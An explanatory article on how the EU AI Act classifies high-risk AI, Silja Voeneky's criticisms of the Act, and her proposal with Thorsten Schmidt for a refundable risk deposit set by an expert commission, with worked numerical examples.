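# Silja Voeneky on the EU AI Act's risk categories and rigidity

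## The AI Act's risk categories and Voeneky's writings on them

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers companies and public authorities in every sector, and its rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm.

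Silja Voeneky (Vöneky in German) is a professor of international law at the University of Freiburg who works on human rights and the governance of AI and biotechnology. In *Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Vöneky (2020) traces her approach to her time directing a Max Planck research group on biotechnology governance in Heidelberg and to her work at Harvard Law School in 2015–2016 on existential risks, meaning those that could wipe out humanity. She and the bioinformatician Rolf Backofen now chair the research network behind the University of Freiburg's *Adaptive Governance of Emerging Technologies (AdGovEm)*, whose members look for ways to update rules as new information about a technology comes in.

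Voeneky has argued that the Act leaves serious risks uncovered and adapts too little to new technology. She and the mathematician Thorsten Schmidt have proposed a supplement to such laws. To judge her argument, readers need to know how the Act classifies AI and which version of it she was working from.

### The four levels

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's online guide to the law. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Some of the bans have exceptions, such as one that lets police use live facial recognition in public places in narrowly defined cases. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without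 their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

High-risk systems are one level below these practices, and companies may sell them if they meet a long set of requirements. The third level carries only transparency duties. For example, the provider of a chatbot must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, has almost no new duties.

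The levels can overlap, so a system that chats with job applicants may be high-risk and also subject to the transparency duties. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall outside the four levels and have their own chapter. A low risk level does not by itself make a product legal. The Bundestag research paper *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025) stresses that the Act is not a complete code, that a product must satisfy every EU law that applies to it, and that whether a hospital may use a given AI system also depends on medical law.

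### Two routes into the high-risk class

Most of the Act's obligations concern the high-risk level, and a system can reach it by two routes, both in Article 6.

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through product safety law. Section A of Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. A surgical robot is a medical device that needs a certificate from an outside assessor, and a fault in its software could injure the patient.

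Cars, aircraft, ships and trains are in Section B of the same annex, and the high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly. Corresponding requirements are to be added to each sector's own rules "in due course", according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

The other route depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Software that sorts CVs for an employer is high-risk because recruitment is on the list, but the same technique applied to the employer's invoices would not be.

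Most of the resulting duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under Articles 9 to 15, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training and test data of adequate quality, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must give customers usable instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs, and make it suitably accurate, robust and cybersecure. The provider must also keep a quality management system.

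Providers must complete a conformity assessment before they sell a high-risk system. They do this themselves for nearly all the uses in Annex III; only biometric systems may need an outside body. For products, providers follow the procedure in the relevant product law. The 2026 amendment clarifies that if this law lets a manufacturer choose between self-assessment and an outside body, the manufacturer keeps that choice when the product contains high-risk AI. After sale, providers must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

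### How the class changed between 2021 and 2024

The 2021 draft already had both routes and eight areas in Annex III, but it automatically classed a system as high-risk if its intended purpose matched a listed use, however small the system's part in the final decision. A program that only removed duplicate applications from a recruiter's inbox could have faced the same requirements as one that ranked the applicants.

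The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted its position in December 2022. It exempted listed systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. It also removed deepfake detection by police, crime analytics and the checking of travel documents from the list, and added critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance.

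In June 2023 the European Parliament reversed the test, so that a listed system would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider who saw no such risk would have to notify the national authority, which would then have three months to object. Parliament also wanted to add systems meant to influence voters and the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms.

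The compromise in the final law is Article 6(3). A system with a listed use escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. At least one of four conditions must hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
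- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The legislators gave examples in the recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles. A program that sorts incoming documents into categories performs a narrow procedural task, and one that polishes the language of a finished text improves completed work. A program that checks afterwards whether a teacher departed from their usual grading meets the third condition. However, a system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means that it automatically processes their personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work or their finances. A CV sorter that scores applicants therefore remains high-risk, while the duplicate finder can be exempt.

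The provider makes this judgement. Negotiators dropped Parliament's three-month review. Instead, the provider documents its assessment, registers the system in an EU database and gives the assessment to an authority on request. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system, but the provider does not have to wait for its answer before selling. The final high-risk list kept insurance and influencing voters but removed platforms' recommender systems. Commentators on Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional law, counted the high-risk rules among the most controversial parts of the final text.

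In 2026 the European Parliament and Council changed the high-risk class again, this time for products. They judged that the old definition of a safety component risked covering too many systems. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance, performance optimisation or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. They also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I and told the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. They left the uses in Annex III unchanged and kept the exemption in Article 6(3), with a shorter registration form.

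### What applies in December 2026

Companies do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The original law would have applied them from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to regulated products. The 2026 amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates.

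The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules in Article 6 and the requirements and duties up to Article 27. The only exception is the paragraph that requires the Commission to issue guidelines on classification. The rules on conformity assessment, post-market monitoring and incident reports are elsewhere in the Act, and the legislators did not expressly postpone them. But these rules have no practical effect for now, because without Article 6 no system is legally high-risk. The prohibitions, the transparency duties, the rules for general-purpose models and a mild duty to support AI literacy among staff already apply.

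A high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold before then, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The main reason for the delay was missing technical standards. If a provider follows an official harmonised standard, its system is legally presumed to comply. Without such standards, companies have to work out for themselves what requirements such as adequate data quality mean. The updated version of the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026,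 and the others are still in preparation. Several member states were also late in setting up their supervisory authorities.

### Voeneky's texts in order

All the items below predate the 2026 amendment. They vary considerably in type, and only some are Voeneky's work alone.

- May 2020: Vöneky issued the revised version of *Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper in a Freiburg law series that grew out of a journal article from the same year. She is its only author. It is about human rights and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, and it came out eleven months before the 2021 draft, so it cannot count as criticism of the Act.
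- 2021: Voeneky and Schmidt published the German version of a joint chapter on regulating high-risk AI products.
- 2022: The English version of the chapter followed. It is an academic text, part legal analysis and part mathematical model. The 2021 draft is one example in it among several, next to the EU's medical device rules and German traffic law, and the two authors say outright that they do not mean to analyse the draft in detail.
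- Probably before August 2024: A press statement, the University of Freiburg's *Containing the risks of new technologies without hampering innovation*, included short quotations from Voeneky, Backofen and the philosopher Oliver Müller. The university wrote that the EU's AI law "will come into force", which points to a date before 1 August 2024 but does not fix the month.
- 2024: Voeneky and Schmidt contributed "Regulating AI in Non-Military Applications: Lessons Learned" to a research handbook on warfare and AI. The details are in the University of Freiburg's *Workshops, Presentations and Lecture Series*, the research network's list of talks and publications.
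- 2025: Voeneky published a book chapter of her own in a German volume on AI in research and universities. It has the same main title as the 2020 paper, but the new subtitle names the EU AI Act and "the Need for Adaptive International AI Regulation".
- 6 April 2025: She gave a talk in Dubrovnik, "Risk, Rationality, and Regulation – AI and Biotech Regulation in the EU", at a seminar on EU law. The university published a one-paragraph abstract, which deals with the final Act and with EU plans to deregulate new genome editing techniques.

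Voeneky makes her case most fully in the 2022 chapter, but it discusses a draft of the Act that had neither Article 6(3) nor a chapter on general-purpose models. The 2025 chapter and the Dubrovnik abstract are better evidence of her view of the law the EU adopted.

The call for "adaptive regulations" in the press statement is Backofen's, as the original release from the University of Freiburg shows, although the phrase is close to Voeneky's own vocabulary. Members of her research group have also published on the Act without her, and the judgements in those publications are their own. Becker and Feuerstack, in *Die EU-KI-Verordnung*, give an overview and assessment of the final law with a focus on universities, and thank Voeneky for her comments. In 2023 the same two and their colleague Nora Hertz compared the Commission's and Parliament's versions.

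## What Voeneky finds wrong with the Act

Voeneky's most specific criticism of the AI Act is in a few pages she wrote with Schmidt about the 2021 draft. They published it in German in October 2021, in *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien* (Schmidt and Vöneky, 2021), and repeated and extended it in English a year later, in *Fostering the Common Good* (Voeneky and Schmidt, 2022). They thought the draft might leave out some dangerous products and that it let companies sell high-risk AI without a permit. They also thought its penalties were weak and that it lacked rules on who pays for damage. They did not reject the draft, however, and in the German version they credited it with sensible rules.

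### Dangerous products outside the list

Voeneky and Schmidt define an AI product as high-risk if it could cause major damage to individual rights, such as life and bodily integrity, or to common goods, such as the environment or a state's financial stability. Most of the uses in the draft's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and lie detectors for the police, are listed because they affect people's rights.

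In 2022 the two authors called it "open for debate" whether the class should also include autonomous and semi-autonomous cars, planes, drones and ships, certain medical products such as brain–computer interfaces, and financial trading systems. In 2021 they had named only the medical products and the trading systems.

The product route already covered part of this list. Voeneky and Schmidt point out in a footnote that a brain–computer interface with a medical purpose is a medical device, so it could be high-risk by that route. The device law also covers equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull with electric currents or magnetic fields, even if the maker sells it only as a consumer gadget. That rule does not cover equipment that only records brain activity, so a headset that reads brain signals for a video game could fall outside it.

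The Act only partly covers AI in cars, aircraft, drones and ships, since both the draft and the final version leave the requirements for it to each sector's own law. How strictly the EU regulates the AI in an autonomous car therefore depends on what it later writes into vehicle law.

Trading systems are the clearest gap in the Act, because the product safety laws behind the product route do not cover them and Annex III does not list them. Voeneky and Schmidt recall the flash crash of 2010, when a quickly completed order set off automated selling and wiped out nearly $1 trillion of US share value for several minutes. They worry that nobody knows how a self-learning system will react to situations it was not tested in, and that such systems could destabilise the whole financial system if many firms used them. EU financial law does require firms to test their trading algorithms and keep risk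 controls on them, so the gap is smaller in EU law as a whole than in the AI Act.

They also count autonomous weapons as high-risk, though as a special case. Both the draft and the final Act exclude AI made only for military purposes.

### No permit before sale

Voeneky and Schmidt also consider the requirements for high-risk AI too light, so adding more products to that class would not satisfy them. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the EU must run clinical trials and obtain a public authority's approval. A provider of high-risk AI needs only a conformity assessment, which it often carries out itself. Voeneky and Schmidt conclude that the draft set a lower threshold for high-risk AI than EU law sets for drugs and vaccines. Outside assessors do not reassure them either, because each member state has to set up the authority that supervises these assessors, and the assessors may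 subcontract parts of their work.

Voeneky and Schmidt find the same weakness in the EU's medical device law, which requires a special consultation before sale for certain devices in the highest risk class, but no permit. They see no clear reason why a device that acts on the brain should face a lower threshold than a drug, particularly if people use it without medical need. They overstate the contrast somewhat, since the law generally requires clinical investigations for implants and other devices in the highest class.

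In the notes to its proposal, the Commission defended internal checks combined with strong enforcement after sale as a reasonable solution, because regulation was at an early stage, the sector was very innovative and expertise in auditing AI was only now building up. Voeneky and Schmidt doubt this argument. One difficulty is that authorities need much the same expertise to check products after sale.

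They also note that the draft did not follow the precautionary principle, which guides EU environmental policy and holds that states should act against serious threats even when the science is uncertain. Applied to AI, the principle would make the lack of auditing experience a reason for stricter checks.

Permits also face a practical objection. A medicine stays chemically the same after approval, but companies update their software all the time, so a permit could soon be out of date. Voeneky and Schmidt accept that a threshold set too high keeps useful products off the market, while one set too low lets unsafe products through. They propose that companies pay a deposit before sale, in addition to any checks a state already has.

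### Fines and exemptions

Voeneky and Schmidt find it striking that the draft set only upper limits for fines. The limits for companies ranged from €10 million to €30 million, depending on the breach, and the draft left the severity of the penalties to the member states. The limits for the EU's own institutions were only €250,000 and €500,000.

The two authors leave out an important part of the rule, which capped a company's fine at the fixed sum or a share of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. For the gravest breaches the share was 6%, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could have faced a fine of €6 billion. The final Act raised this top limit to €35 million or 7%, but lowered the limit for breaches of most high-risk duties from €20 million or 4% to €15 million or 3%. The point about discretion still holds, because a high limit does not require an authority to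 impose a high fine.

Voeneky and Schmidt also object to Article 47 of the draft, which let national authorities allow a high-risk system onto the market for exceptional reasons before its conformity assessment was complete. These reasons included public security, health, environmental protection and "the protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets". They put "(sic!)" in front of the words about industrial and infrastructure assets.

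This exemption is narrower than their short mention suggests, because the authority could grant it only for a limited period while the provider completed the assessment. The final Act keeps the exemption in Article 46, including the reference to industrial assets.

### Why checks and lawsuits can fail together

The argument behind these objections applies beyond AI. Voeneky and Schmidt distinguish, with some simplification, between states that mainly check products before sale and states that mainly let injured people sue afterwards. The EU often takes the preventive approach, while the United States relies on lawsuits in many sectors. Voeneky and Schmidt think both approaches have major shortcomings, even when combined.

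Companies can get around checks before sale, especially when they understand a new technology better than the authorities do. One example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which US regulators had certified before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Voeneky and Schmidt cite an analysis that blames excessive trust in numerical performance requirements, an inadequate design process and a lack of independent verification by experts.

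Their other example is the diesel scandal. Volkswagen's cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only during it. In both cases the manufacturer needed official approval, which is more than the AI Act requires for most of the uses in Annex III.

Lawsuits come only after the damage. A company may weigh a small, uncertain risk of being sued later against large profits today and decide to sell an unsafe product. Bankruptcy weakens the threat further, because a company with €10 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether it causes €20 million of damage or €2 billion.

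Here Voeneky and Schmidt point to the opioid crisis in the United States. Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy while facing thousands of lawsuits. In September 2021 a judge conditionally approved a settlement that devoted potentially $10 billion to fighting the crisis and protected the company's former owners, the Sackler family, from future opioid lawsuits. The US Supreme Court rejected this protection in June 2024, which makes the example less stark, but any compensation still comes long after the harm.

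US regulators had approved OxyContin as a prescription drug, and the approval did not prevent the opioid crisis. This supports the claim that permits and lawsuits can both fail in the same case, but it is also a reason to doubt that a permit like those for medicines would make AI safe.

German traffic law illustrates a different problem, in which legislators let companies set the standard. Since 2017, section 1a of the Road Traffic Act has let people use highly or fully automated driving functions, provided they use them for their "intended purpose". (Even the fully automated functions still need a driver who can take over.) Neither the law nor a government regulation defines this purpose, so the carmaker can define it. Voeneky and Schmidt consider the rule too vague and argue that it may violate the German constitution, which requires laws to be clear to the people they govern. They also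 criticise parliament for passing it before the federal ethics commission on automated driving had published its report. They acknowledge that Germany's 2021 rules for autonomous cars are more detailed. Those rules include some for accidents in which the car cannot avoid all harm.

The AI Act also uses intended purpose, although Voeneky and Schmidt do not make the comparison. Whether a system has a use listed in Annex III depends on the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a provider can influence the classification by how it describes its product. The final Act limits the effect of this by imposing the provider's duties on a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

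### Liability law since the draft

The 2021 draft had no liability rules of its own. Voeneky and Schmidt doubted that the Act could sufficiently reduce the major risks of high-risk AI unless this problem was solved. In the German version, Schmidt and Vöneky add that the draft could let an unsafe product onto the market without any cover for the damage. They knew that the Commission was planning separate liability rules, which the English chapter mentions in a footnote. In September 2022, a month before that chapter appeared online, the Commission proposed two directives.

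One of them, the AI Liability Directive, never became law. It would have helped people sue under national law when someone's fault led an AI system to harm them. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

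The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It replaces rules from 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Under both sets of rules, the victim of a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The new directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It also lets courts presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

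This answers part of the objection. If defective software in a surgical robot injures a patient, the patient can claim compensation without showing what the manufacturer did wrong. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves such losses to the customer.

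Discrimination and invasions of privacy, which are among the main dangers of the uses in Annex III, do not count as damage under the directive either. A job applicant whom a CV sorter unfairly rejects has suffered no injury and lost no property. She would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. The withdrawn directive could have made it easier for her to get evidence from the company.

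Bankruptcy also remains a problem, because the new directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is insolvent.

Politicians reopened the debate over AI liability rules in autumn 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new attempt. Recent incidents with AI agents had raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. Later in October, Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that EU lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back. New liability rules would close some of the gaps, but they would not address Voeneky and Schmidt's broader concern that companies discount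 the risk of future lawsuits.

### How her view of the Act's flexibility changed

Voeneky's early remarks on the Act's flexibility were fairly favourable. In 2021 she and Schmidt wrote that the Commission could add to Annex III when necessary and so react to new developments at short notice. In 2022 they wrote that this power "promises that the regulation might not be inflexible".

Both versions contain a footnote with almost the opposite concern, that the elected legislature has less say in what counts as high-risk if the Commission can change the list. Voeneky and Schmidt saw only a "very loose thread of democratic legitimacy" for such changes and were unsure whether the added flexibility was worth it.

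By late 2023 Voeneky was more critical. The University of Freiburg published its press statement on 29 November 2023, less than two weeks before negotiators agreed on the main points of the final law. In it, she welcomed EU action but said that regulation must be "proportionate and also adaptive". The university paraphrased her as saying that the draft did not yet take this sufficiently into account. She wanted rules that contain risks quickly and do not hamper innovation.

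In the abstract of her April 2025 talk in Dubrovnik, which the University of Freiburg published, Voeneky writes that the adopted Act has loopholes but does not name them. She asks whether other regulatory approaches should reduce certain risks, and she looks for ways to achieve "greater risk-based 'adaptability'" in future regulations of both AI and genetic engineering. It is therefore unclear which of the 2022 objections she still held.

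Judging by their stated subjects, her two most recent book chapters deal less with this change. Geiß and Lahmann (2024), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the 2024 chapter with Schmidt as a study of what military regulators can learn from civilian AI rules. The title of Vöneky's 2025 chapter calls for international rules, but this was not a new idea for her. In 2022, she and Schmidt had already suggested their scheme as a blueprint for a treaty.

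The shift in tone may be smaller than it looks. The power to amend Annex III lets the Commission bring new uses under the same requirements. Voeneky and Schmidt expect more from adaptive regulation, with experts reassessing each product regularly, possibly every year, and adjusting the company's deposit as new data comes in. The Act could therefore have an amendable list and still not be adaptive enough in their sense. Voeneky does not explain the shift, and she does not call the Act "rigid" in the 2022 chapter, the press statement or the abstract.

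## Her alternative: a deposit set by an expert commission

Voeneky and Schmidt borrow the idea of a deposit, which they call regulatory capital, from the requirement that banks hold capital against possible losses. Their scheme would supplement permits, conformity assessments and liability law, and they present it as compatible with the 2021 draft of the AI Act. A state without an AI law could also adopt the scheme.

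### From first classification to repayment

The scheme starts with a law that lists the kinds of product that count as high-risk at first sight. A company that wants to sell one, such as a self-driving delivery van, must submit it to a commission of independent experts. The experts use data on the van and similar vehicles to assess the risk. If the van is too new for such data to exist, they propose test cases to produce some.

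If the experts confirm that the van is high-risk, they write scenarios describing what damage it could cause and how likely each outcome is. They set the deposit based on these scenarios and the company's finances. They also decide how to measure any damage that occurs later.

The company pays the deposit into a fund before the van goes on sale. Research and development require no payment. If the van injures a pedestrian, the fund compensates her out of this company's deposit, and the company pays whatever the deposit does not cover.

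The company also has to collect data on how the van performs in traffic. It may not sell the van without a test mechanism, which is a transparent procedure for checking the van against a safety benchmark that the commission sets. Since the van must also pass enough of the tests, this part of the scheme works much like a permit.

The commission adjusts the deposit at its regular re-evaluations. After a reasonable time, such as five to ten years, the company gets its money back if the product has caused no damage. Taken literally, this condition is very strict, because any fleet of vans will cause some minor damage in ten years. Elsewhere Voeneky and Schmidt write that the company gets the money back once the product has proved low-risk, which is a more workable test.

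The law would fix only the core of the scheme, so the commission and each state could treat products differently. Voeneky and Schmidt imagine a country with an ageing population and poor public transport. It might lower its permit threshold to get autonomous cars sooner and rely on the deposit to cover the damage. In the German version, Schmidt and Vöneky add a minimum standard that AI replacing a human driver should drive at least as well as one.

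### Why companies ignore the largest losses

Voeneky and Schmidt support the deposit with a model of a company that chooses between two products. Both succeed with the same probability and bankrupt the company if they fail. The riskier product earns more when it succeeds and causes larger losses when it fails. The company picks the product with the higher expected utility:

E[ u(w₁) · 1(w₁ > 0) ]

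Here w₁ is the company's wealth at the end, u converts wealth into utility, and E is the probability-weighted average over all outcomes. The last factor is 1 if the company survives and 0 if it goes bankrupt. The bad case therefore adds nothing to the average, and the company always chooses the riskier product, however large the losses might be.

In an example with invented numbers, a company starts with €100 million, each product has a 1% chance of failing, and the company's utility equals the money it has.

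| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth if the product succeeds | 110 | 120 |
| Wealth if it fails | −50 | −2,000 |
| Value to the company, counting bankruptcy as zero | 108.9 | 118.8 |
| Expected loss that others bear | 0.5 | 20 |
| Value after a charge equal to that loss | 108.4 | 98.8 |

Without a charge the company chooses B, although B could do 40 times as much uncovered damage. With the charge it chooses A.

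The result depends partly on the assumption that both products fail equally often. If B failed 10% of the time, its value to the company would drop to 108 and the company would choose A even without a charge. Companies in this model do care about frequent failures, because such failures reduce their profits.

Voeneky and Schmidt set the regulatory capital, ρ, so that the company has to take the uncovered damage into account:

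ρ = (g / c) · P(w₁ < 0) · ES

P(w₁ < 0) is the probability of bankruptcy, and ES, the expected shortfall, is the average loss left uncovered when bankruptcy happens. g is what each euro of uncovered loss costs the public, and c is what it costs the company to part with a euro today. If both are 1, the formula gives the charges in the example, 1% of 50 for product A and 1% of 2,000 for product B.

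### Does a refundable deposit work like a charge?

The formula comes from research on banks. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, derived it as part of a tax, which banks do not get back. They advise regulators to keep charging banks for deposit insurance even when the insurance fund holds more than it needs, because the charge gives banks a reason to take fewer risks.

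Voeneky and Schmidt's equations also treat regulatory capital as money the company never gets back, but their scheme returns it if all goes well. In the example, a company that deposits 20 for product B has a 99% chance of recovering it, so its expected loss on the deposit is only 0.2. B is still worth 118.6, and the company still chooses it.

Going without the money for years also adds to the company's cost. To reverse the choice, the total cost would have to reach about half of the deposit. If the fund pays no interest, that takes ten years when the company's capital costs a little over 7% a year, or five years when it costs about 15%. A start-up may well face capital costs this high. For a large company with cheap credit, a five-year deposit of this size would be a weak deterrent.

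The deposit also falls far short of the damage, although Voeneky and Schmidt write that it would ensure compensation for all of it. Under their formula, the deposit for product B equals the expected loss of 20, but an actual failure leaves 2,000 uncovered and the company bankrupt. A deposit of 2,000 would cover that amount, but a company that starts with 100 could not pay it, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

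The bank tax has a second part, which Voeneky and Schmidt leave out for simplicity. It charges each bank for the harm it does by running short of capital when the whole financial system is short as well. AI trading systems would need something similar, since they too could endanger the financial system.

### When experts disagree or do not know

The commission's experts will sometimes disagree. Suppose one thinks product B fails with a probability of 0.5% and another says 1.5%, which would mean deposits of 10 and 30. Voeneky and Schmidt would use credibility theory, a method from insurance mathematics, to give more weight to the expert with the better record. Each expert's weight depends on the variance of their past estimates, which measures how widely those estimates scattered. If the variances are 1 and 3, the first expert gets a weight of 3 / (1 + 3), or 0.75, and the second gets 0.25.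 The deposit is then 0.75 · 10 + 0.25 · 30 = 15, compared with 20 for a plain average.

The commission could also take the highest or lowest estimate, but Voeneky and Schmidt consider this easier to manipulate, since a single expert could then determine the deposit. Their own method may give a high weight to an expert who always guesses too low by the same amount, because that expert's variance is small. It is also limited for disasters that have never happened, because no expert has a record on them.

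The deposit is also very sensitive to the estimated probability. If product B has a 0.1% chance of failing, the formula gives a deposit of 2. At 5% it gives 100, which is all the money the company started with.

Voeneky and Schmidt define risk broadly enough to include events whose probability nobody can state, yet their formula needs a number. They suggest extreme value theory, which estimates rare, large losses from the pattern of smaller ones. Acharya and colleagues do this for banks, using share prices on the worst 5% of trading days to estimate losses in a real crisis. A new AI product has no such history, although compulsory monitoring might eventually supply one.

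For deeper uncertainty, Schmidt and Vöneky refer to non-linear expectations. In a cautious version, the commission works with a range of probabilities and takes the highest expected loss within it. A range from 0.1% to 5% would give a deposit of 100 for product B, so whoever chooses the range largely determines the deposit. They acknowledge that an exact valuation of this kind goes well beyond their paper.

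The extreme case is superhuman AI, which Voeneky and Schmidt describe as a low-probability, high-impact scenario that might threaten human existence. They expect companies to pursue it anyway, because the possible profits, like the possible losses, are beyond any scale. In the German version, they add that ignoring the danger can even be rational for a company, and that guidelines for controlling the development of such systems are urgently needed.

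They do not calculate a deposit for superhuman AI, and it is hard to see how they could. If the losses have no limit, the deposit would have to be unlimited too, and no fund can compensate for human extinction. The timing is also a problem, because companies must pay the deposit only before sale, and a dangerous system may already be running in a laboratory by then. A ban would fit their diagnosis better. They do note that the 2021 draft's human oversight requirement could be read as forbidding companies to aim for superhuman AI.

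Many researchers would also dispute that the probability is low. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. The median respondent put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more.

### Objections and replies

Voeneky and Schmidt answer several objections. One is that start-ups, unlike banks or Google, lack the money for a deposit. They reply that investors often finance unprofitable companies for years (Tesla's first profitable year was 2020) and would accept a deposit that is returned if nothing goes wrong. The deposit might also draw investors' attention to risks that the founders play down. If investors still hold back from a product that would benefit society, the state could help, as Germany did in 2020 when its development bank KfW bought a minority stake in the vaccine developer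 CureVac.

The formula makes this objection harder to answer. It counts only losses that exceed a company's means, so the companies that could most easily afford the deposit would pay the least. A company with assets of 10,000, for example, could itself pay for the failure of product B and would owe no deposit.

Voeneky and Schmidt argue that waiting to regulate products until they exist means regulating too late. Critics of early regulation say that nobody can write sensible rules before then. Voeneky and Schmidt reply that a commission can start with a rough estimate and correct it, whereas legislation is slow.

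The commission also needs experts independent of the industry. Voeneky and Schmidt would use transparency rules to keep people with close ties to a company out of decisions about it, and they expect a mix of disciplines to prevent one-sided judgements. They point to the ethics committees that review drug trials in Germany and the country's expert commission on genetic engineering. Parliament should set out in law how the commission appoints its members and reaches its decisions, so that it does not become an "expertocracy".

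Bank regulators' experience suggests that this may not be enough. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal to supervise AI developers somewhat like banks, recommends a waiting period before officials can join an AI company, disclosure of private meetings, and technical staff who can check companies' claims. It also describes how banks reduced the capital they had to hold by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. International regulators responded by barring banks from using their own models to bring risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. AI companies would face the same temptation under Voeneky and Schmidt's commission, because it relies on them for monitoring data and test mechanisms.

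Careful companies might also fear that a common fund would make them pay for careless ones. Voeneky and Schmidt would prevent this by reserving each company's deposit for damage from its own products. But separate accounts remove the main advantage of a fund. If 100 companies each deposited 20 for a product like B, the fund would hold 2,000, enough to pay for one failure, whereas with separate accounts the victims of that failure would get 20. Voeneky and Schmidt mention making the whole fund liable, but the state would then have to guarantee the other companies' refunds.

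A proposal published by Lawfare, a US website on law and security, takes the opposite approach and recommends shared residual liability, under which the leading AI companies together pay for damage that the responsible company cannot cover.

One moral objection to requiring a deposit for autonomous weapons is that it could legitimise them. Voeneky and Schmidt support a ban but consider a meaningful treaty unlikely. Without a treaty, they argue, a deposit would at least help close a gap in international law that might let a state avoid paying compensation when such a weapon unlawfully kills civilians.

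### Insurance, fees and bonds

Voeneky and Schmidt reject compulsory insurance, although it is more familiar and could pay out far more than a company deposits. They argue that insurers may not offer cover for new products with little data, or for rare disasters of unknown probability. Companies would also have to pay for the insurer's costs and profit. Germany's genetic engineering law provides for compulsory insurance, but the government never issued the decree needed to put it into effect. A 2005 Antarctic agreement on environmental damage had still not entered into force when they wrote, and they see its insurance requirement as a major obstacle.

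Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear power. Under Trout's proposal, developers of the most capable AI models would be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault, and would have to buy insurance. Trout expects the insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and advise them on prevention. A deposit fund would not do these things by itself, so in Voeneky and Schmidt's scheme the commission is responsible for them.

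Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, accepts that some AI risks are uninsurable and proposes that the government cover them. Developers would have to pay fees based on their risk, which experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate in surveys. This is close to Voeneky and Schmidt's commission, but two differences address weaknesses in their scheme. The fees would help pay for safety research instead of being returned to the companies, so they would deter more than a deposit does. The surveys would also use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which encourages honest answers even when nobody can check them against the facts, by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

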